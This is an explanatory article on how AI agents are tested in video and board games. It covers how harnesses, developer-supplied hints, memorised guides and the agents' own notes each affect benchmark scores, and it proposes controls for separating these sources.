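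VideoGameBench, a 2025 benchmark, was much stricter than most Pokémon projects. Models worked from raw screenshots, pressed buttons and played in real time. According to Hu, the best frontier models completed 0.48 percent of the benchmark, and scores on Pokémon Crystal ranged from 0 to 0.9 percent. Since Fable 5's runs on FireRed, those figures are mainly of historical interest.

Keeping some of the games secret prevents developers from building special tools or writing advice for those games before the test. But preventing contamination requires the games to be new, because a model may recognize a secret game from its first screen if it is an old commercial title with published guides.

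### ARC-AGI-3 and its rules on harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, built such games for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is a series of puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what the keys do or how to complete a level. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level.

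The foundation has released 25 games publicly and keeps 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, because even a new puzzle can have a familiar format. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used the correct number codes for colors, although the prompt didn't explain the codes or name the benchmark.

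The score rewards efficiency as well as success. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a completed level as

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first level can get at most 1/21, or 4.8 percent.

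At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Under the official rules, every model received the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. The foundation justified this with an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The model could evidently read the grid and control the game, but the harness's strategy worked only for some puzzles.

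Even this official set-up was a kind of harness, because it carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first.

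The foundation has since changed its practice. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, official results now use one of two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The technology blog Noqta reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, distinguishes such general-purpose settings from harnesses built specifically to solve the benchmark, which remain prohibited.

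ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the private games for commercial models. The 62.7 percent score mentioned earlier came from the Standard harness and cost $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. The comparison is unusually clean because the same organization ran the same model on the same games, and neither harness contained advice about them. Better memory alone raised the score by 37 points, but the test doesn't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of condensing the conversation. The Provider Adapter also makes it harder to compare different companies' models, since each company's own software determines what its model retains.

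### Strands Agents' 99.95 percent

A general-purpose harness has produced an even larger reported gain. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares that score, which Claude Opus 5 reached with the company's software for building agents, with 30.16 percent, given as the model's current score. The harness works as follows:

1. It writes the current grid to a text file and adds it to a log of the whole game, so the model never needs a screenshot.
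2. The model searches the log and writes small programs to test its ideas about the rules.
3. It writes a list of planned actions to another file.
4. The harness carries out the plan, records the results and calls the model again.

The 70-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness, because the two scores appear to come from different games. Strands Agents refers to 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and *Schema* confirms that outside researchers don't generally have access to the others. ARC Prize's official scores come from private games, which are harder. The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human solutions. Strands Agents did not replay solutions, but its developers could see the games while they built the harness, and by then other people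 had been publishing work on them for months.

The post also says that GPT-6 Astra needed a "custom harness" for its near-perfect score. ARC Prize's description doesn't support this, because the Provider Adapter preserves reasoning and condenses conversations but isn't specific to these puzzles. Strands Agents' tools for files and programs are general-purpose too, but the code around them handles ARC-AGI-3's grids and action names. To measure what the harness adds, someone would have to run Opus 5 on the same 25 games with the Standard harness, or ARC Prize would have to run the Strands harness on the private games.

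There is some evidence that tools like these aren't enough without a strong model. In May 2026, the foundation adapted OpenClaw, another general-purpose harness, to the benchmark and gave its agent memory and the ability to run code. The agent scored 5.2 percent on the public set, according to *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. Karten and colleagues report that the best official score at the end of June was only 1.5 percent, for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is a newer model, and the two harnesses differ in many details, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 5.2 and 99.95 percent came from the model or the harness. But a model has to form good hypotheses about a game before a tool for testing them helps much.

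## Game advice supplied by the developer

A developer can also put knowledge of the game into the harness, so that the model has less to work out. The effect of this advice is easy to measure if the developer adds it deliberately and runs the agent with and without it, but much harder if the advice builds up in a prompt that the developer keeps correcting.

### Infocom games with and without the hint booklets

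*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 language models on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the company behind Zork. In the 1980s, Infocom published hint booklets called InvisiClues, which gave a series of increasingly explicit hints for each puzzle. For example, in the hints for a puzzle about a dam's control panel in Zork I, the first is that the player can turn a bolt, the second is that this takes a wrench, and the third is that the player has to activate the panel.

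Each model played every game once with the complete booklet in its context and once without it, for up to 500 commands. Phan and colleagues measured progress by checkpoints on the way to the end of the game, because the games' own scores often reward side activities. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Progress without booklets | Progress with booklets | Games finished without | Games finished with |
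|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 0 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 0 | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |

All 22 models got further with the booklets, and together they finished 28 of their 550 games. No model finished a game without the booklets. Extra playing time did not make up for the missing advice, since another 300 commands without the booklets took GPT-5 only from 37.8 to 41.2 percent.

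The models differed in how well they used the advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini made almost the same progress without the booklets, but Gemini was 28 points ahead when both had them. A booklet is long, and the model has to find the hint that fits its situation and turn it into commands. So if a developer gives two models the same hints, the better model may still score higher, but the ranking partly measures how well each model uses a guide.

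Even the runs without booklets gave the models some information about the game. Both conditions included the text of the "feelies", printed items that came in the game's box, because some puzzles are unsolvable without them. Anyone who bought the game would have had these too, so it makes sense to treat them as part of the game. The prompt also named the game, which could help a model remember what it had read about it, a possibility Tsai and colleagues raised about ChatGPT and Zork in 2023. If the models had been able to recall and apply everything in the booklets, supplying them would have added little. The large gains therefore suggest that even the best models couldn't do this, but they don't show how much of GPT-5's 37.8 percent came from memory.

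The models are from August 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably get further without help. The design is still good because it changes only the advice and keeps the model, the game and the rest of the harness the same.

### Who made the decisions in Jev's Pokémon run

Sometimes the advice is part of the choices the agent gets. In September 2026, a developer said that a decision model called Jev had beaten Pokémon Red in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev is not a language model. It picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends.

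At least two other parties therefore shaped the decisions. The software around Jev determined which options were on the list, Jev picked one, and Claude helped when this led nowhere. Jev made choices throughout the game, but somebody or something else had already ruled out most of the bad options.

How much the list helps depends on what its items are. Suppose an agent in Viridian City needs a specific sequence of ten button presses to reach the shop. A player pressing the Game Boy's eight buttons at random would get it right about once in a billion tries (8¹⁰). A player choosing at random from "go to the shop", "heal the team" and "train in the grass" would go to the shop a third of the time, and would soon have Oak's Parcel without knowing anything about the game. Comparing Jev with a random picker that has the same list and the same coach would show how much Jev's own choices mattered.

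The coach, Claude Opus 5, is a separate source of knowledge. It answered 97 percent of the questions about Pokémon Red correctly in the quiz by Ashok and colleagues, so it could have given Jev parts of a walkthrough without anyone writing one. This information would be pretraining exposure for Claude but a hint for Jev, because it came from neither the game nor Jev's own training.

Downing's headline compares Jev with chatbots that stalled for months. The agents on the Claude stream did stall, but they had to choose their own buttons or destinations. Because the comparison is between two whole systems, it doesn't show that Jev is better than a language model at deciding what to do in Pokémon.

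### How a prompt accumulates advice

Most developers add game advice gradually, without setting out to write a walkthrough. When the agent gets stuck, they read the log, add a line to the prompt that would have prevented the problem, and start again. Each line may look like a bug fix, but after enough failures the prompt covers most of the places where a player could get stuck. Developers disclose only some of these hints, such as the advice about the Lift Key that *Gemini Plays Pokemon* lists as an exception.

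Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMEM*, automated this process and published a list of the changes, which makes it possible to see what kind of advice accumulates. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and kept its notes in files. It played NetHack, a set of short tasks called MiniHack that run on the same engine, and the survival game Crafter. The revisions worked as follows:

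1. The agent played a fixed set of episodes.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the complete logs, the notes and the agent's code, and looked for the causes of failures.
3. Claude rewrote the code, the prompts or the layout of the files.
4. The new version played the same episodes. Wu and colleagues kept it only if its average score was higher.

After four rounds in MiniHack and two in NetHack, the harness contained these additions. Wu and colleagues don't sort them into general and game-specific ones, but most are easy to classify:

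| Game and version | Addition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| MiniHack 1 | Warning when the agent paces back and forth or repeats a move | General |
| MiniHack 1 | Rules for individual tasks, such as a sheet on box-pushing puzzles | Game-specific |
| MiniHack 2 | Record of visited squares and of neighboring directions still unexplored | General |
| MiniHack 2 | Recent actions loaded into the prompt automatically | General |
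| MiniHack 2 and 3 | Instruction to answer questions about direction with one word, later with a shorter prompt | General |
| MiniHack 3 | Instruction to go to the goal staircase when it is visible | Game-specific |
| MiniHack 3 | Instruction to try an unexplored direction after returning to the same square | General |
| MiniHack 4 | Meanings of map symbols in each task | Game-specific |
| MiniHack 4 | Change of direction after hitting a wall, detours around lava, notes on nearby doors | General |
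| NetHack 1 | Map with one entry per square and a shorter action log | General |
| NetHack 1 | Strategy file with the main goal and safety rules already filled in | Game-specific |
| NetHack 1 | More rules of the game, for instance on corpses that are unsafe to eat | Game-specific |
| NetHack 2 | High-priority instruction to descend when on or next to a downward staircase | Game-specific |
| NetHack 2 | Automatically updated files on the character's status and belongings | General |
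| NetHack 2 | Warning about pacing back and forth | General |

The agent's score rose from 7.5 to 27.5 percent in MiniHack and from 0.42 to 1.57 percent in NetHack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to better memory alone, since they hadn't changed the model's weights at this stage. Some of the additions do improve memory, such as the new map, which replaced a file that had filled up with thousands of duplicate entries. But a rule about corpses is knowledge of NetHack, whichever file it is in. Each version also combined several changes, so the effect of better notes can't be separated from the effect of advice using these scores.

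The instruction to descend is an especially valuable hint because it suits the benchmark's scoring even better than it suits the game. To win NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and carry it back out, but the benchmark measures progress by dungeon level and experience level. In Crafter, Claude added the tree of crafting recipes and a checklist of the 22 achievements that make up the score. Later, the harness began to block crafting attempts when the agent lacked the right materials, which took that decision away from the agent.

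It's also unclear where Claude got the advice. It may have worked out from the logs that certain corpses had killed the agent, or it may have remembered from NetHack's large wiki that they are deadly. Either way, the agent started its next episode with new advice that had not come from that episode.

The agent in Karten and colleagues' Continual Harness also uses a revised prompt, but it revises the prompt itself while playing and starts without handmade tools. Its additions come from its own play or training, so they don't count as hints.

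The scores of the revised harnesses are probably somewhat too high, because Wu and colleagues used the same episodes to choose which versions to keep and to report the final results. If a revision failed, Claude tried again, so a version that made no real difference could eventually pass by luck. In MiniHack, successes rose from 3 to 11 in 40 episodes. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.04 for this difference, without allowing for the selection. NetHack had only five episodes per version.

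A better estimate would take little extra work, because Wu and colleagues already ran the final harnesses on 550 episodes with other random worlds to collect training data for a later stage. The average score in those episodes wouldn't depend on which versions happened to do well in the test. It still wouldn't show whether the advice helps in other games, because every NetHack dungeon has the same rules about corpses. Wu and colleagues made a separate harness for each game, and they leave open whether one harness could work for several.

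### Revised harnesses on games held back for the test

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested revised harnesses on games that had not been used to make the revisions. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which don't explain their rules to the player.

The models wrote and revised the harnesses without human edits:

1. A model used a standard coding program to build a complete harness from a minimal starting kit.
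2. The same model played five development games with this harness.
3. It received the scores, costs and logs and could revise any of the code it had written.
4. It played the five games again and made a second revision.
5. The researchers ran all three versions on the five development games and on 20 others. The model never got feedback from those 20.

Lehmann and Vahdati did this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. That produced 27 series of harnesses, 81 versions and 2,025 game evaluations. The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

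| Games | First version | After two revisions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.13 | 34.55 | +8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | 27.34 | +2.80 |

The 95 percent interval for the gain on held-out games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so on average the revisions may have done slight harm, made no difference, or helped considerably. With 27 series, the study could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. The held-out score rose in 15 series and fell in 12.

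The evidence for a gap between the two groups of games is stronger. Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap as the gain on the development games minus the gain on the held-out games. The gap is 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. About two thirds of the gain on the development games therefore didn't carry over to the held-out games.

This closely resembles the generalization gap in CoinRun, although training changed the network's weights in CoinRun, and here the code around the model changed while the weights stayed fixed. In both cases, the system became better adapted to the examples that had guided the changes. More training levels narrowed the gap in CoinRun, but Lehmann and Vahdati always used the same five development games, so we can't tell from their results whether more games would also narrow the gap. One of the five had a large influence,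 and leaving it out of the calculation reduces the gap to 3.02 points.

A harness can fit particular games too closely without containing any facts about them. In one series, three development games had used up the harness's limit of 100 decisions, so the model raised the limit to 120 and made several other changes. The new version did much better on the held-out games, but a limit chosen this way could suit only the games that prompted it. Testing on held-out games can catch this problem, but checking the prompt for hints would not.

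The models could also have kept an earlier version when a revision didn't help, but they changed at least 84 lines of code every time. Choosing whichever of the three versions did best on the development games would have raised the average gain on held-out games to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing most of the results, so it needs a new test.

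Tycho, a harness that Lehmann and Vahdati developed with a colleague, scored 100 on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5. This doesn't show that people revise harnesses better than models do, because the developers had used all 25 games to choose between four versions of Tycho, which left no held-out games. Comparing people with models would require giving human developers the same five games and keeping the other 20 from them.

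### Would the sentence hold in another game?

A developer can check a prompt for hints by asking whether each sentence would still be true and useful in a different game of the same genre. A sentence that fails this test is a hint. The comparison game should come from another series, because Pokémon games, for example, share many rules and characters that don't exist elsewhere.

Nous Research's *Pokemon Player*, a published instruction file from a company that develops AI agents, contains advice of every kind:

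| Advice, shortened | In another Pokémon game | In another series of role-playing games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save before risky fights | Holds | Holds | No hint |
| Take a screenshot every few steps | Holds | Holds | No hint |
| Characters can jump down ledges but not climb them | Usually holds | Often fails | Hint about the series |
| Water beats fire, ground and rock | Holds | Fails at least in part | Hint about the series |
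| The move Focus Energy makes critical hits rarer, because of a bug | Holds only in the oldest games | Fails | Hint |
| Use water or grass creatures against Brock | Holds only where Brock is an opponent | Fails | Hint |
| Deliver the parcel from the shop in Viridian City | Holds only in a few games | Fails | Hint |

The hints in this file are acceptable because it is for people who want to watch an agent play. But it would be misleading to use the file in a test and describe the agent as playing unaided.

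Some hints in the file are easy to overlook. Nous Research includes sample entries to show the agent how to format its notes. One lists the current goal as getting the parcel from the shop in Viridian City, and another gives the shop's location as the northeast. A developer might delete the list of gym leaders but leave these examples in.

Developers can also apply the question to a tool if they first write down the assumptions built into it. A pathfinder that accounts for one-way ledges, like the Deepest team's, encodes "the player can't climb ledges", and a menu item for going to the shop encodes "the shop is worth visiting now". The general parts of a pathfinder, such as finding the shortest way around a wall, would pass.

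Whether advice counts as a hint can depend on how broadly the developer defines the genre. "Take the stairs down" is good advice in many dungeon games but not in all of them. In such cases, it's safer to count the advice as a hint and disclose it.

A reworded hint can also pass this test. "The old man will move once you have delivered the parcel" clearly fails. "If someone blocks a road, look for an errand in the nearest shop" would be true and useful in many role-playing games, but a developer who wrote it after watching an agent get stuck in Viridian City would be giving away much of the same answer. The wording alone doesn't reveal this, so the developer should record when each line was added and which failure prompted it. The developer can then run the agent without the suspicious lines, as Phan and colleagues did with the booklets, and try the complete prompt on games that nobody looked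 at while writing it.

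## Improvement over repeated play and from the agent's own notes

An agent can also gather its own advice by playing a game several times and taking notes. If its score rises across attempts while the model's weights, the harness and the game stay the same, this is the most direct sign of in-context learning. Memorized guides and the harness's map and pathfinder don't easily explain the improvement, because they were the same on the first attempt as on the tenth.

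A high score on the first attempt is no such sign, because any of the other sources could produce it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that a strong system can score well without learning anything, while a weaker one may improve a great deal and still score lower. They gave agents six series of related tasks, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar database or playing poker against the same opponents. Each system did the tasks with its memory of the earlier ones and again without it. The gain is

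(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that averages 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has gained 0.2 of the remaining 0.8, or 25 percent. With a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gain of 18.2 percent and GPT-5.4 had a gain of 7.8 percent, although Claude's overall score was no higher.

A single success after many failures is weaker evidence of improvement than a rising average. In Gemini's run on Pokémon Yellow Legacy, Karten and colleagues count about 20 attempts at the final series of battles before Gemini won. Gemini kept rewriting its battle instructions during these attempts, so it may well have learned something. But an agent with a constant 5 percent chance of winning per attempt would have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of winning at least once in 20 attempts.

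### Repeated play of Earthborne Rangers

The best-known test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which uses an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The agent repeatedly plays the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and can complete up to 21 objectives. It gets the rulebook, a card database and a map. The software periodically condenses the agent's conversation, so the agent has to write down any details it will need later. The agent is also told that only the last playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

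Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported the first results on July 1, 2026. Scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The agents kept making the same tactical mistake, often chasing objectives before dealing with the threats around them. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds out of a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about 5 rounds. Because of this mistake, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round, and their days lasted fewer than 8 rounds.

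The agents also experimented too little. The strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest, yet they tried few of the 32 basic types, and Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than some older models. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted, so a low practice score doesn't always show the best an agent could do.

In another condition, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide is a hint, like the Infocom booklets, so any improvement from it isn't learning, but it indicates how much good notes could help an agent. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives with the guide, which Epoch AI considered modest for an answer key. A revised guide that recommended a specific deck and listed steps to follow had a larger effect, so the first guide was partly responsible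 for the modest gain. The agents could evidently use advice that they couldn't write themselves.

### From flat scores to improvement

On July 27, Epoch AI introduced a better measure of learning. It is the better of the last two scores in a run of ten playthroughs minus the better score in a separate run of only two, in which the agent knows that it must do well immediately.

A fair comparison of early and late play uses the better of two scores for both. Suppose an agent scores 6 or 10 objectives with equal probability and never learns. Its average score is 8, but the better of two scores averages 9. Comparing the better of two late scores with the average early score would show an average gain of one objective, even though the agent hadn't improved.

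By this measure, the models tested in July showed no detectable learning, and some did worse after practice. GPT-6 Astra's scores then jumped, but the improvement was harder to interpret. According to an October 7 update summarized on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning. The best human player had used it too, and earlier models had played it without realizing its potential.

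Epoch AI had banned the card on September 22 because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of one trick. Finding a trick can be learning, but a perfect score doesn't show whether Astra found it through practice or by reading the card database before its first game. Runs of two playthroughs with the card allowed could show which, since an agent that exploited the card right away wouldn't have needed practice.

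By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. In early December, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. It's unclear why Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives didn't count as substantial, though it came from only one setting. Either way, the conclusion in the title of the July report no longer holds.

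The comparison with humans is less exact, because nobody can erase a person's memory and start again. Epoch AI took the 13 people who finished its human study and subtracted the better of each person's first two scores from the better of their last two. They knew their first games didn't count, so they may have held back in those games, which would make them look like faster learners than they were. But the game transcripts showed no sign that they held back.

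The harness also affects these scores. When Epoch AI condensed the conversation at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as most models gained from practice in October. A learning score is therefore meaningful only if both runs use the same setting.

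### Guides written from exploration

Earthborne Rangers explains its rules in text. In GameBoyWorlds-Execution, the other half of their benchmark, Ashok and colleagues tested whether an agent could work out the rules of Game Boy games by exploring and then write its own guide. They used five series with two games each and allowed exploration only in the first game of each series. Their method has four steps:

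1. A small program learns by trial and error to reach unusual screens. Its reward is higher the less a new screen resembles those it has already seen.
2. Later rounds reward only screens that earlier rounds hadn't found.
3. A language model looks at the most rewarding snippets of play and writes down what they reveal. In Deja Vu, for instance, the player has to select an eye icon before clicking on an item to inspect it.
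4. The model merges these lessons into a guide. When the agent gets a task, it picks out the relevant entries and uses them in its planning.

With these guides, Gemma 4 31B completed 41.5 percent of the 500 test tasks on average, compared with 40.7 percent without them, or about four more tasks. (Ashok and colleagues describe this as a 2 percent improvement, which is relative to the original rate.)

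The average change is small, but some games had larger gains or losses. Completion rose from 72 to 88 percent in Bomberman Pocket and from 66 to 72 percent in Sword of Hope 2, neither of which the program had explored. It fell by about a sixth in Pokémon Crystal, by a quarter in the second Deja Vu game and by 29 percent in the first. The guide for Deja Vu came from that first game, so poor transfer to a new game can't fully explain the declines. But the agents had completed so few Deja Vu tasks that the drop amounts to only about three tasks out of 50.

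The guides still did better than the alternatives. Ashok and colleagues also had the agent invent tasks, practice them and train on the attempts it judged successful. Unlike in-context learning, this training changes the weights, and it cut average completion to 22.6 percent. They suspect the agent often misjudged whether it had succeeded. An agent that writes notes about its own play can make the same mistake.

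### Separate layers of memory in Slay the Spire 2

Most agents reread a growing record of their play, which makes it hard to tell which part of the record helped. The harness that Cheng and colleagues built for Slay the Spire 2 instead writes a new prompt for each decision, without this record. The prompt has up to five layers: general instructions, the legal moves, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and strategic advice for particular situations. The researchers can switch off one layer without changing the others.

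They had Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games at the lowest difficulty under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no summaries or strategic advice | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no summaries or strategic advice | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and advice written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and advice from filled-in templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
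| Full prompt, advice written by people, and summaries of earlier runs | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

Strategic advice made the largest difference, with six wins against three, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). When the conditions are pooled, agents won 18 of 30 games in the three with advice and 7 of 20 in the two without (p = 0.15). If the true win rates were 60 and 30 percent, a tester would need about 42 games per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

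Even a significant result wouldn't have shown that the agent learned, because people wrote the advice in two of the three conditions. The summaries came from earlier play, but adding them produced no further wins. Cheng and colleagues also froze all the layers, so the agent couldn't accumulate anything over the ten games.

In a separate experiment, they did let the agent update its memory between runs. It moved up a difficulty level after each win and tried again after each loss. It got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8 out of 10 with updates, but stopped at levels 2 to 4 without them. This looks more like learning, but the highest level reached also depends on luck and the number of attempts. A repeat with current models would probably need a harder starting level, because Ou and Chen found that scores on the original game were rising quickly.

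### An agent that rewrites its harness

In *Continual Harness*, the agent starts with the minimalist harness and can change nearly everything around the model except the game itself. At regular intervals, the same model takes on a second role, the Refiner. It reads the recent log, looks for failures such as walking in circles, and makes four kinds of changes:

1. It rewrites the prompt.
2. It creates, edits or deletes sub-agents, which are instances of the model with instructions for one job, such as battles.
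3. It turns successful sequences of actions into reusable programs and repairs programs that have crashed.
4. It adds or updates entries in the agent's memory.

The game continues from the same point after each revision. On Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3 Pro reached all 31 milestones at a median cost of $130, compared with 98 percent for $215 in the minimalist harness. The much weaker Flash-Lite fell from 20 percent of the milestones to between 3 and 13 percent. A model has to be fairly capable to write tools that help it.

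The clearest sign of learning is in the navigation programs. Karten and colleagues compared the routes these programs produced with the shortest possible ones. At first the routes were nearly 50 percent longer, but the gap soon fell below 10 percent and stayed there. They measured only the best tenth of the programs, so these figures overstate how well the agent navigated overall. Most of the programs used standard search methods that the model knew from training, and during play it learned how to make them work on these maps.

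This progress is both learning and scaffolding. A pathfinder the agent wrote does the same job as one a developer wrote, and someone who saw only the final harness couldn't tell who wrote it. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) drops the distinction between learning and scaffolding by defining learning as a series of updates to the harness while the model stays fixed. It also sets a useful requirement that whatever worked reliably before an update must still work afterward.

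To identify where progress came from, a tester can save the starting harness and record who made each later change. The developer supplies the Refiner and its instructions, so they count as harness help, but what the agent writes with them does not. Comparing the minimalist harness with the self-revising one measures the combined effect of the developer's help and the agent's writing.

Self-written tools can also make a mistake last longer. During the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant and wrote a tool to select it from a menu. It also wrote in its memory that it must trust the tool's output. But it called the tool incorrectly, so each call only pressed Down. Gemini repeated the call 842 times over three and a half hours before it found that the Power Plant wasn't on the menu.

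### Taking notes away or passing them on

The simplest control is to wipe the notes, as Asawa and colleagues did by running each system without memory of earlier tasks. Their best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full conversation history, gained 25.4 percent. In poker, the scores with and without memory were nearly the same. Rereading the full history generally worked better than dedicated memory systems, which sometimes kept outdated information. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may use their notes better.

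Wiping an agent's memory is harder in the middle of a long game, because the agent also forgets where it is and what it was doing. An outside auditor asked Epoch AI to test agents without notes or without condensed conversations. Epoch AI considered this impractical because a conversation fills up several times per playthrough, so it instead used the runs with only two playthroughs. A tester could also let the agent take notes during each playthrough and wipe them only between playthroughs.

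A less drastic control is to keep only the current state. In Pokémon, that would be the agent's location, team, items and immediate goal, but not lessons such as how ledges work. The simplest agent in the Slay the Spire 2 experiment played roughly this way and won three of ten games. Two publicly available agents that used the same main model but reread their whole record played five games each and won none. This suggests that an agent can win without a long history, but Cheng and colleagues caution that the systems differed in many other ways, including the game version.

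The third control gives an agent's notes to a new run that starts from the beginning of the game. Karten and colleagues did this with the memory, programs and sub-agents from successful runs. On Emerald, Gemini 3 Pro then reached 96 to 100 percent of the milestones for $110 to $140, about the same as when it started with nothing. Their account of Pokémon Red is inconsistent. According to the main text, agents that inherited a harness and kept revising it needed fewer button presses to reach each milestone than agents starting from scratch, but according to the appendix, they fell behind even the minimalist harness.

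The appendix attributes the decline to agents no longer using what they had inherited. Only 6.4 percent of their calls to sub-agents went to inherited ones, and the new ones worked less well. Agents also left most of their stored memories unread. A handover can therefore fail because the notes were bad or because the agent ignored them, and a tester has to check the log to find out which.

Notes don't necessarily help a different model either. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models advice and summaries prepared for Gemini. The average score of Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while that of DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 41.3 to 33.8. These changes may be due to chance, since each condition had five games and neither model won any.

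### Remembered facts in the notes

None of these controls shows where the contents of the notes came from. In FireRed, Claude Fable 5 wrote down the Oak's Parcel errand 141 turns before the game showed it. If a fresh run received those notes and walked straight to the shop, it would seem to have benefited from the first run's experience, although the key fact came from training. The rules of GameBoyWorlds-Execution have the same gap. They forbid outside documents, but the model writing the guide may already know the game, and the quiz on Pokémon Red suggests it often does.

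Recalling a memorized walkthrough can make scores rise from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent spends its first attempt at Pokémon Blue looking for the tea, an item found only in the remakes, then notes that it is playing the original. On the next attempt, it can follow the right guide from memory. It learned one fact by playing, but most of the improvement comes from the guide.

A tester can separate what an agent learned by playing from what the model already knew by first asking the model to write notes about the game before it has played. The tester then starts one fresh run with empty notes, another with the notes from memory, and a third with notes from a completed run. If these runs take 1,000, 800 and 500 turns to reach the first badge, the notes from play save 500 turns, but the model could have saved 200 of those with the notes it wrote from memory.

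The tester can also delete from the completed run's notes every fact that the agent wrote down before the game had shown it. If a fresh run does just as well with the remaining notes, the deleted facts weren't responsible for the improvement.

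## A test design that separates the three sources

A tester can combine the quizzes, unfamiliar games, harness comparisons and controls on notes in one experiment, but the runs it needs depend on the claim being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run anything. This matters here because people make at least three different claims about agents that play games.

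### Three claims

To test a company's claim that its product finishes the game, the tester runs the whole product, which consists of the model, the harness and anyone who steps in during a run. One finished run proves that the product can finish the game, and more runs show how often it does and at what cost. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call long, closely watched tests like this open-world evaluations, and count Claude Plays Pokémon among them. They also caution against using a few such runs to rank agents.

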